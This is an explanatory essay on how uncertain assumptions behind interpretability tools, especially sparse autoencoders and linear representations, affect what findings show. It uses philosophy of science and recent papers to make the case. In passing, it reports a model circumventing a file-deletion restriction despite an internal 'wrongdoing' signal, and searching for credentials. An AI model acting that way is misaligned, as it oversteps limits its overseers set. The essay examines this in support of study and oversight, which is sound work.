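# How research programmes proceed when the assumptions behind their tools are uncertain

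## What research tools assume, and why that matters in interpretability

Interpretability is the branch of artificial-intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. A training process, rather than a programmer, adjusts the network's millions or billions of numbers until it performs well, so researchers need instruments to find out how it arrives at an answer. All instruments rest on assumptions. Anyone who reads a thermometer, for example, assumes that the liquid inside expands steadily as it warms. The instruments of interpretability rest on assumptions about how networks store information, and researchers already know that some of these fail in some networks. Philosophers of science have argued for over a century about what to do in that position.

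One episode in Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview shows the difficulty. During training, an early version of the model received a request for a code change that involved deleting files. A bug had left out the deletion tool, so the model emptied the files instead. As it generated this plan, a component that Anthropic had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic's researchers took the reading seriously enough to worry that if training rewards a model for ignoring a restriction when it internally represents doing so as morally wrong, the model could learn to ignore other restrictions too.

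The component was part of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent (Anthropic calls it a "feature"), and a person or another AI system names it after looking at the texts that activate it. The claim that the model represented guilt therefore depends on the assumption that models store concepts as directions. If this model stores guilt in some other form, or has no such concept, an SAE will still express the model's activity as a sum of directions, and a person or AI system will still name them.

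### What a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem worked out the logic of this situation early in the twentieth century. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that a physicist cannot leave theory outside the laboratory door, because without theory no instrument reading means anything. A prediction therefore never follows from the hypothesis under test alone. Write H for that hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary hypotheses (the assumptions that are not under test but without which there is no prediction), and E for the predicted observation:

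Suppose a hypothesis H and assumptions A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ together imply a result E. If E does not occur, at least one of H, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ is false.

The experiment shows that there is an error somewhere, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us".

One of Duhem's examples concerns what an instrument measures. F. E. Neumann held that in polarised light the vibration runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener deduced that if Neumann was right, two suitably arranged beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. He tried it, found no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light measures the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that if brightness measures potential energy instead, Neumann's hypothesis is compatible with Wiener's result.

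Duhem confined the argument to physics. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all beliefs. He argued that we test our beliefs against experience together, as a web, and that a person can keep any one of them by changing enough of the others, even, in principle, the laws of logic. Quine thought some of these changes were more sensible than others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains; people mostly prefer the smallest change that works.

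Successful predictions also depend on auxiliary assumptions. In the Mythos Preview case, H is the claim that the model represented its plan as wrongdoing, and E is the active latent. Linking the two requires at least four assumptions: that the model stores concepts as directions, that the SAE's dictionary contains the right direction, that the label describes it correctly, and that the latent was not simply responding to words about guilt in the text. Anthropic took steps to address the last assumption. Its procedure flagged transcripts on which a latent reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set, then discarded groups of transcripts where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.

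A missing latent is just as ambiguous. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes work on a model's refusal of harmful requests. SAEs trained on the model's general pretraining text mostly had no good latent for refusal, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did. A researcher with only the first kind might have wrongly concluded that the model had no concept of refusal, when the cause was the choice of training text.

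In *How to do things with theory*, Dethier argues that researchers use auxiliary hypotheses less as premises than as instruments, which have to be reliable for their job rather than true. Dethier is objecting to Duhem's picture, which, taken strictly, would undermine much of science because auxiliary hypotheses are often not exactly true. Newton's and Huygens's rival theories of gravity implied different shapes for the Earth, and so different variations in the strength of gravity from place to place. Experimenters measured that strength with pendulums, using the formula a = 4π²l/T², where a is the acceleration due to gravity, l the pendulum's length and T its period. The formula is false because it ignores the width of the swing. With a swing of 5 degrees to either side, the true period is about 0.05 per cent longer than the formula gives; at 60 degrees it is about 7 per cent longer. Huygens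 told his experimenters to keep the swing small, which made the formula accurate enough for their measurements.

There are three separate questions: whether the assumption is true, whether the tool is reliable for the job at hand, and whether the particular finding is true. The pendulum formula is reliable even though its assumption is false. The SAE without a refusal latent may have failed even though the model does store refusal as a direction. An unreliable tool can still produce a true finding by luck.

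Dethier's reply works well for pendulums because physicists know where the formula breaks down and by how much. Interpretability researchers don't know this about the assumption that networks encode concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem why a network encodes a concept this way in one setting but not in another.

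### Activations, directions, probes and interventions

A language model takes in words and puts out words, and in between it computes long lists of numbers called activations, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains for lay readers. The model computes them in stages called layers. Each neuron in a layer contributes one number to the list, so a layer with 512 neurons turns each token (a word or word fragment) into a list of 512 numbers.

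We can picture such a list as a point in a space with 512 axes, one for each neuron. A direction is an arrow in that space that combines neurons in fixed proportions, such as "some of neuron 3, less of neuron 40, minus a little of neuron 212". To find how far an activation x extends along a direction d of length one, we multiply their matching entries and add the results, which is written x·d. A single neuron is also a direction, the one along its own axis.

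Researchers who already know which concept they are looking for often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations. They collect sentences, label each one (for example, as past tense or not), record the activations x, and fit a direction w and an offset c so that w·x + c is positive when the concept is present. A good score means that the information can be read from the activations, but not necessarily that the network uses it.

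Researchers test what a model uses by intervening on it, which means changing an activation and seeing how the output changes. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model is completing "the capital of France is", and researchers replace one of its activations with the corresponding one from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation carried some information about the country. Researchers can also set an activation to zero, or add a chosen direction at every token, a method called steering.

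### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a network encodes concepts as directions in the space of its activations. Sharkey and colleagues break it into two parts. When several concepts are present at once, their vectors add, and when a concept is present more strongly, its vector is longer. Together these give an activation vector x ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …, where each d is a concept's direction and each s is its strength. Much of the idea's appeal came from a 2013 discovery about the vectors that early language models assigned to words. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if the model represented gender as a direction.

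Some researchers state a strong version of the hypothesis, that all of a network's concepts are represented as directions, and others a weak version, that some are. Lee and colleagues point out that the strong version has counterexamples, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. They add that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a failed case was not one of the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

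Lee and colleagues propose to repair the claim by restricting it to one model, one place in that model, one concept and one body of data. The concept is linearly represented there if some matrix W and offset b exist such that Wx + b predicts it with an average error over that data of at most a stated tolerance ε. That the model also uses the representation is a separate claim, and testing it requires an intervention.

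A network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello shows how much a probe's results can depend on the concept it is trained to detect. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones in the network's activations were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which looked like evidence against linearity. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained probes to tell "my" stones from "your" stones, and accuracy reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer. As Duhem would have recognised, the poor scores counted against a set of assumptions together, not linearity alone, and the false one was that the network sorts stones by colour.

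Most uses of SAEs also assume superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A space with 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, so a measurement along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) gives this as a reason for caution, because the overlap can blur the clean separation into concepts that makes linear representations attractive. A network can tolerate the interference only if concepts are sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are absent from any given input.

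### From the cat-and-car neuron to the sparse autoencoder

Early interpretability researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, an idea they borrowed from neuroscience, where the "neuron doctrine" treats the single nerve cell as the basic unit. But Geoffrey Hinton had already suggested in 1981 that representations need not line up with single units, and from about 2015 researchers kept finding artificial neurons that did not stand for one thing. By 2020 the classic example was a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic. Language models have them too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

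Superposition offered an explanation for why each neuron takes part in many concepts. If a network has more concepts than neurons, it must spread most concepts over many neurons, so the concepts share neurons. Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on very small networks and artificial data in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They found that superposition can arise by itself in training when each useful concept is rare in the data. One of their models computed absolute values, which showed that a network can calculate with overlapping concepts as well as store them.

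The same work suggested three ways out. One was to build networks without superposition, another was to find the overlapping directions in an already trained network with a technique called dictionary learning, and the third was to combine the two. Bricken and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the toy models, tried the first option. They gave it up because neurons were still polysemantic even in networks trained with only one neuron able to be active at a time, a constraint that rules out superposition completely.

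Their explanation uses one neuron, either on or off, that has to help predict the next token in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Because this loss is lower, training leads to the second arrangement, and the neuron ends up with two meanings. Superposition also predicts polysemantic neurons, but finding them doesn't prove superposition, because training can produce them for this other reason.

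The remaining option was dictionary learning, but its standard algorithms also had problems. Bricken and colleagues worried that some were too powerful and might find structure that the network itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder is weaker, and its architecture is more like that of the layers it is used to study. It can also handle very large datasets. Other groups independently arrived at the same tool at about the same time.

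In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) present this route, from a hypothesis to a toy test to a practical instrument, as a model for the field. It is a good route, though the toy test establishes less than it may seem to. The toy networks showed that superposition can happen when concepts are sparse. The claim that superposition is what mainly happens in a large language model was an extrapolation, and Sharkey and colleagues still call it unclear whether the hypothesis is fundamentally true or merely useful. Even the starting point, that single neurons are mostly uninterpretable, was disputed again in 2026.

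### Inside a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and works out a strength for each latent:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ

Here Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights, b and bₑ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so that a latent is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that are on:

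x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and the full set of them is the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

loss = (squared distance between x and its reconstruction) + λ × Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term rewards accurate copies. The second, the sparsity term, penalises the total strength of the latents, so that training favours good copies that use few latents. The number λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Fixing the length of the directions matters because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions, without making anything sparser.

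Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer of a small language model. They used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and studied one with 4,096 most closely. Finding the strengths of 4,096 latents from 512 neuron activations has no unique answer in general. It becomes feasible if nearly all of the strengths are zero, so sparsity is both an assumption about the network and a condition that makes the calculation possible.

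The sparsity penalty biases the results even when every assumption holds. Suppose the only concept present has strength 2. A single latent that points in the right direction and has activation f gives a loss of (2 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the best activation is 1.95, slightly below the true strength.

### Three concepts in two neurons

A layer with two neurons is enough to show the rest. Suppose the network stores three concepts, Arabic script, DNA sequences and Hebrew script, as directions 120 degrees apart: Arabic (1, 0), DNA (−0.5, 0.87) and Hebrew (−0.5, −0.87). Both neurons are polysemantic. The first goes up for Arabic and down for the other two, and the second goes up for DNA and down for Hebrew. Suppose also that an SAE has found exactly these directions, and that its encoder measures x along each of them with zero offsets.

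| What the text contains | Activation x | SAE's reading (Arabic, DNA, Hebrew) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic, strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 |
| DNA, strength 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| Arabic and DNA, strength 1 each | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three, strength 1 each | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is active at a time, the readings are exact, even though there are more concepts than neurons. When two are active, the SAE finds the right pair but at half their true strength. When three are active, their vectors cancel out and it finds nothing. These errors do little harm if concepts rarely occur together, as when few texts mix Arabic and DNA, and this sparsity is what makes superposition workable.

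Suppose instead that the two neurons hold a single variable, the month of the year, laid out on a circle with January at (1, 0) and each later month 30 degrees further round. May is then at (−0.5, 0.87) and September at (−0.5, −0.87). An SAE with the same three directions would have latents that people would name January, May and September. For March, at (0.5, 0.87), it would give half January and half May, and the poor reconstruction might make someone suspect a problem. With twelve latents, the SAE could reconstruct every month perfectly by using one latent for each, and nothing in its output would show that the months form a circle.

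### How a latent gets its name

An SAE produces numbered latents without names. Researchers usually name a latent by collecting the texts on which it is most active and having a person, or another language model, say what they share. Sharkey and colleagues warn against relying heavily on this step alone. Annotators gave the same direction in the language model BERT dramatically different meanings depending on which body of text the examples came from, and people can find plausible interpretations of directions chosen at random.

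Bricken and colleagues tested a label more carefully, using several checks on a latent they named "Arabic script". Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. When they removed the latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. A second model, trained from a different random start, yielded a latent whose activity correlated with the first at 0.91. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script; the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The removal test is the strongest evidence here, because an SAE is trained without regard to what the network does next, so the effect on predictions is new evidence. But Bricken and colleagues chose this latent partly because it was easy to check. A computer can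 recognise Arabic letters, but there is no such test for a concept like guilt.

A latent's label is also not enough to establish what the latent does. In one episode, Mythos Preview had been searching for passwords and other credentials. When Anthropic's researchers strongly amplified a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code", the model searched less and refused more often. Someone going by the label alone would probably have predicted the opposite. The researchers suspect that the latent represents disapproval of such code as well as the idea of it.

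Researchers have kept using SAEs despite all this, and it is hard to say they should have stopped. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team calls SAEs valuable for studying safety-relevant behaviour. Its complaints are practical. A short transcript can produce thousands or even millions of readings, many of them about syntax. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and they say much of this literature invokes the hypothesis to justify tools like SAEs. In their view, findings made with these tools still stand as observations about particular models and data, but the case for the method is weaker wherever nobody has tested the assumption. A researcher who sees that a latent called "guilt" is active knows that the assumption holds for some concepts and fails for others, and has to decide what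 to do next without knowing whether it holds for guilt.

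## Listing a tool's assumptions and finding where they fail

A researcher deciding how far to trust a latent called "guilt" can start by listing everything that must be true for its readings to indicate guilt. For an SAE, most of the list follows from the equations. The decoder rebuilds an activation by adding up directions, which makes sense if concepts are directions and their vectors add. The sparsity penalty makes sense if only a few concepts are present at once. Naming latents one by one makes sense if each has one meaning. Anyone who treats the dictionary as the model's own list of concepts also assumes that there is only one such list, and anyone who trusts the readings assumes that training found it and that the encoder applies it correctly.

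These assumptions can fail separately, as they did in the small network that stored Arabic, DNA and Hebrew in two neurons. Its SAE had exactly the right dictionary but halved the strengths of Arabic and DNA when both were present. A slower method that searches for the smallest total strength that rebuilds the activation exactly would have found the true strengths, so the encoder was at fault. When all three concepts cancelled out, the sparsity assumption had failed, and no method could have recovered them.

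Some assumptions are harder to spot because they come from the architecture. Hindupur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projecting Assumptions* that each latent is active in some region of activation space, and that the encoder's design limits the shapes such regions can take. In the standard encoder, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, so the region's boundary is flat. The latent can stand for a single concept only if a flat boundary separates the activations that contain the concept from those that don't. Other encoders allow other shapes and so bring other assumptions. A researcher who already knows how a concept is laid out in activation space can choose an encoder to suit it.

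### Some concepts, or all of them

The linear representation hypothesis has a weak version, that some concepts are directions, and a strong version, that all are. Many claims need only the weak version. Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, separated the two in 2024 in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith thought the weak version was well supported and the strong one much more speculative, because finding many directions is poor evidence about what else a model contains.

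The "strong feature hypothesis" adds a second claim, that each direction, taken alone, stands for something a person can understand. If both claims are true, a big enough dictionary completely describes the model. Smith doubts both. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. A network might well have one too, but people would struggle to identify it from the texts on which it is active. A chess program can prefer one move to another because a long search through possible continuations came out better, without storing that reason anywhere. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search like this inside a language model. The example shows only that a system can act for a reason that no dictionary would contain.

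Enlarging the dictionary can even make the description worse. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large enough SAE could instead learn nine latents, one for each combination such as "red square", and readers of the dictionary would not learn that the model handles colour and shape separately. Smith later thought the post should have been called "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong".

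How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. One working direction is enough to find that a model represents wrongdoing in one transcript, and the weak version allows for that. A researcher needs the strong version to conclude, from checking every latent, that a model contains no dangerous concepts. Some AI safety proposals rely on such a complete check, so their proponents have far more to prove than a team that uses SAEs to look for examples.

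### Asking papers to state what they assume

Published interpretability papers seldom list their tools' assumptions, according to *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026). The paper focuses on causal claims, such as the claim that a certain group of components produces a behaviour. Economists who claim to have found a cause normally state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which their data could reveal one, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same. For SAEs they list four: the dictionary matches the model's own units and not some arbitrary alternative, latents don't break down into simpler ones, each latent has a single meaning, and the latents together capture everything that affects the behaviour.

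Lin and Liu object most to a practice they call validation metric substitution, in which a paper reports a good score on some measure without explaining why that measure would support the causal claim. In steering, for example, if amplifying a latent changes what a model does, then that direction affects the behaviour. But the direction may not be one of the units in which the model computes, since a mixture of two units, or a piece of one, could have the same effect. In a 2024 case they describe, Makelov and colleagues changed what looked like the right direction and got the expected behaviour, then got the same behaviour from a direction at right angles to it.

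To document the practice, Lin and Liu examined ten papers that they handpicked from four lines of research. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None ran a test that could have falsified an assumption, though three included a partial check. Five substituted a metric outright and three did so in part. The two that did not were both about how such methods fail.

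A second audit covered 30 papers and used two independent coders. Again the coders found no dedicated section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 papers substituted a metric, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't normally show whether a paper had such a section, so finding none means little. They also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed their assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu blame unclear papers, but unclear coding rules would have the same effect. The ten-paper audit is better evidence because it included a search of the main texts, though one person did all the coding, and at one point Lin and Liu wrongly place Bricken and colleagues' latents in GPT-2. Lin and Liu don't claim that either audit measures how common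 the problem is.

Under their proposed rule, researchers should state in a paper's abstract whether it makes a causal claim, and name the strategy that supports the claim. In the main text, researchers should number their assumptions and give reasons to believe each one. For every core assumption, they should offer a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a statement of what would count against it. They should also discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

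Some researchers will object that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. Lin and Liu reply that the rule doesn't apply to papers that avoid causal language. Others will say that formal rules are premature. Lin and Liu answer that the rule imposes no particular theory of causation and only asks authors to write down what their experiments already require. They offer little against the worry that authors would paste in a standard paragraph and move on, beyond asking reviewers to watch for it. That worry seems serious, because naming an assumption takes no effort. The rule's value comes from requiring a test, which is hard to provide because testing whether concepts are directions, for example, requires knowing what the alternative would look like.

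### Concepts that are not single directions

The best-known alternative is the circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to look for concepts that need more than one direction. They reasoned that if a concept occupies a plane, an SAE's sparsity penalty would make it cover the plane with many latents that point in similar directions. So they grouped similar latents, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, an open model.

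A shape in a plot could still be two separate concepts drawn together, as latitude and longitude make a map. Engels and colleagues therefore required that no rotation split the concept into parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together. They scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents on approximate versions of these tests, and the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They also found that two larger models use the circles to calculate which day or month comes a given time after another. The assumption that one direction is enough for each concept therefore fails, although these concepts are still linear in a looser sense, because each circle lies in a plane, which is a linear part of the space.

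What counts as success also depends on the assumption. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that if concepts are directions, an SAE captures a curve by finding a group of latents that together span the space around it. If concepts are points, a dictionary captures the curve by placing landmarks along it. Under both assumptions, the concept is represented by several latents together rather than by any single one.

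Engels and colleagues also reported that adding "very early" to a day moved the activation towards the day before, which suggested that the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) retested this, mainly on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. When the model was about to predict an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

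Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation steadily around the circle at an early layer. The model's behaviour barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Activations from 32,799 web text excerpts also fell into seven clusters after they subtracted the shifts that all seven days shared. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that lie in a circle. They caution that there are only seven weekdays to begin with, so a concept like colour might behave differently, and that regions where behaviour barely changes may not reliably mark the states a model uses.

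If they are right, the circle is less of a problem for SAEs than it seemed in 2024. A dictionary with one latent for each day would describe the states correctly and leave out only their order. Evidence against an assumption also rests on assumptions, in this case that the points on the curve between the seven days have meaning.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a sharper break with linearity. The researchers trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time, to repeat up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks recorded each symbol's position by a vector's size instead of its direction. Similarly, the number 374 combines three digits in one quantity, and each digit's place shows whether it counts hundreds, tens or ones. The paper calls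 these "onion representations" because the symbols lie in layers and any direction cuts through several of them.

To test this, they swapped symbols inside the network and checked whether it repeated the altered sequence. The table gives the success rate for networks of different sizes.

| Method of swapping | 48 neurons | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single symbols, by direction | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
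| Pairs of symbols, by direction | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Single symbols, by size | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The direction method worked on a small control network with a slightly different task, so its failure here probably wasn't due to a fault in the method. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong version of the hypothesis, but it isn't evidence that large language models use onions, since these networks were tiny and directions replaced onions as the networks got larger. Csordás and colleagues knew the network was storing the sequence somehow because it could repeat it, so when they found no directions they knew to keep looking. Most interpretability researchers lack this advantage, because they don't know in advance that a language model has the concept they are looking for, such as guilt.

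### What a successful linear probe shows

Much of the evidence for linearity comes from probes, but Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a good probe score is weak evidence. If a network computes enough varied functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will match almost any smooth quantity, whether or not the network has learned anything. To demonstrate this, they scrambled the two coordinates of points in a square, fed the results to a small network and trained a probe to recover the original coordinates. Once the network had about 100 neurons, the probe did almost perfectly, even when the network's weights were random.

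They then reversed the test and predicted the activations from the coordinates. If the coordinates are the main thing the network represents, they should explain nearly all the variation in its activations. The coordinates explained 99 per cent of the variation in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, and about 20 per cent in a random network.

Real image models fell in between on the same tests. A probe on the activations of DINOv3, an image model from Meta, explained 88 per cent of the variation in where people and animals stood in drawn scenes. A probe on a random copy of the model explained 33 per cent, or 66 per cent when better tuned. In the reverse test, the positions explained 18 per cent of the variation in the trained model's activations and 2 per cent in the random copy's. Training had clearly added structure, but the positions accounted for a small part of it. On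 two standard sets of test images, however, the trained model did better than the random one on the ordinary probe and worse on the reverse test.

This makes a good probe score weaker evidence that a concept is one of the main axes of a representation. It counts much less against superposition, because a model that stores thousands of rare concepts devotes little of its variation to any one of them. Each concept would therefore do badly on the reverse test even if it were perfectly linear. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that overlapping directions can also make a probe fail on a linear concept.

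Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis by examining SAEs in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. If the hypothesis holds in the form SAEs need, a good dictionary should have few latents active at once and directions nearly at right angles. They trained three kinds of SAE on three image models and three sets of pictures, and the SAEs that did best on one property did poorly on the other. Those with under 1 per cent of their latents active scored 0.84 to 0.99 for overlap between directions, where 1 is the worst. Those with the least overlap, 0.21 to 0.31, had about half their latents active.

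All 27 combinations rebuilt the activations well, explaining 89 to 99 per cent of the variation, but their latents were hard to describe. A language model read captions of image patches, wrote a description of each latent, and used it to predict the latent's activity on other images. Its predictions' average correlation with the true activity ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In a small survey, people's scores on the same task correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but the survey used only 14 images, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

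Despite the title, these results are more about SAEs than about the hypothesis. Overlapping directions may reflect how the image models store concepts or how a particular kind of SAE trains. Captions lose detail, which lowers the scores whatever the latents are like. The results do show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that latents have clear meanings.

### Latents that absorb, split and change with the seed

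The sparsity penalty can produce misleading latents. Suppose a model represents "begins with L" and "lion" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 on the word "lion". An SAE with one latent for each direction needs a total strength of 2 to rebuild the activation. If its "lion" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, that latent can rebuild the activation alone with a strength of √2, about 1.41. Training favours this solution because the penalty is lower, so the "begins with L" latent stays off for "lion" but responds to other words that begin with L. Researchers call this absorption. If two concepts always occur together, using one latent for both also lowers the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate such concepts without further assumptions.

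Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied absorption in *A is for Absorption*, using first letters because anyone can check the answer. They tested Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. No SAE matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. Latents that seemed to track a letter did not activate on some words that began with it, while a different latent carried the information and affected the output. Tuning the SAEs helped only partly, so an inactive latent is poor evidence that a concept is absent. Their method, which finds the latents that best detect a letter and counts the words they miss, has since become a common measure of absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) also uses it.

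Splitting is a different problem. A concept that has one latent in a small SAE may have several narrower ones in a larger SAE, as Bricken and colleagues saw in 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries approach a final list of units. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. About a third of these latents improved performance, which meant they had captured something the smaller SAE had missed. The researchers also trained another SAE on the directions in an SAE's dictionary and found that many latents broke down into combinations of simpler ones.

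Dictionaries of the same size differ too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the same model and data that differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their latents. Paulo and Belrose saw the same problem in several layers of three models. They recommend treating latents as a useful way to break down activations rather than as a list of the features a model uses.

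However, unstable latents don't prove that there is no correct dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives four conditions under which an SAE trained on a random part of the data will, as the data grow, find the same latents as one trained on all of it. Both SAEs must have the same training objective, both samples must represent the same whole, training must come close to the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. When two dictionaries differ, researchers face Duhem's problem again, because any of these conditions may have failed or there may have been too little data.

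Their experiments suggest that the amount of training data is part of the explanation. They compared SAEs for the model Gemma 2 2B that were trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt activations nearly as well, so a researcher who checked only the reconstruction would have missed that just 2 per cent of its latents closely matched those from the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

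Concepts that need more than one direction may explain some of the rest. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 100 known features, with 80 that had their own directions and 20 that shared a plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane has no natural axes, so each training run can produce different ones. If a language model stores the days of the week in a plane, an SAE might represent them with latents that change from seed to seed.

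### Whether there is one correct dictionary

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that splitting is an anomaly only if one assumes a single correct decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, and none of these is the one true level. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one explanation and a process involving ion channels opening and closing in another. Williams and colleagues think a network can likewise have several good decompositions, and that researchers should judge each by how well it helps them understand, predict and change what the network does. An SAE with one latent for dogs and an SAE with twenty latents for different breeds may both be right.

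Many practical findings still hold under this reply. If amplifying a latent reliably makes a model refuse harmful requests, it does so whether or not a larger SAE would split that latent into five. Leask and colleagues similarly suggest choosing an SAE size that suits the task. But an SAE can no longer be treated as an inventory of the model's concepts. The number of latents is a fact about the SAE, not the model, and the absence of a concept from one SAE doesn't show that the model lacks it.

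It also doesn't address some failures. A latent labelled "begins with L" that stays off for "lion" is mislabelled at any level of description. Two SAEs of the same size that share 30 per cent of their latents don't differ in their level of description either. Both may be useful, but someone has to show that for each of them, much as Huygens had to make sure that his experimenters' pendulums swung narrowly enough.

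| Assumption | Known failure | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept is one direction | Days and months lie in a plane; small recurrent networks store positions by size | Many latents with similar directions, or a model that plainly uses information no direction controls |
| Few concepts are active at once, in varying combinations | Concepts that cancel out, or that always occur together | Often invisible in the original data; new texts that separate the concepts can reveal it |
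| Each latent has one meaning | Absorption; latents that break down into simpler ones | A latent stays off where a probe finds the concept, or its description predicts its activity badly |
| There is only one dictionary | Splitting; latents that change with the seed | Training again with another size or seed gives different latents |
| Training finds the dictionary and the encoder applies it correctly | Too little data; wrong strengths when concepts overlap | Good reconstruction but few reproducible latents; a slower method gives different strengths |

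## Working out whether a false assumption spoils a finding

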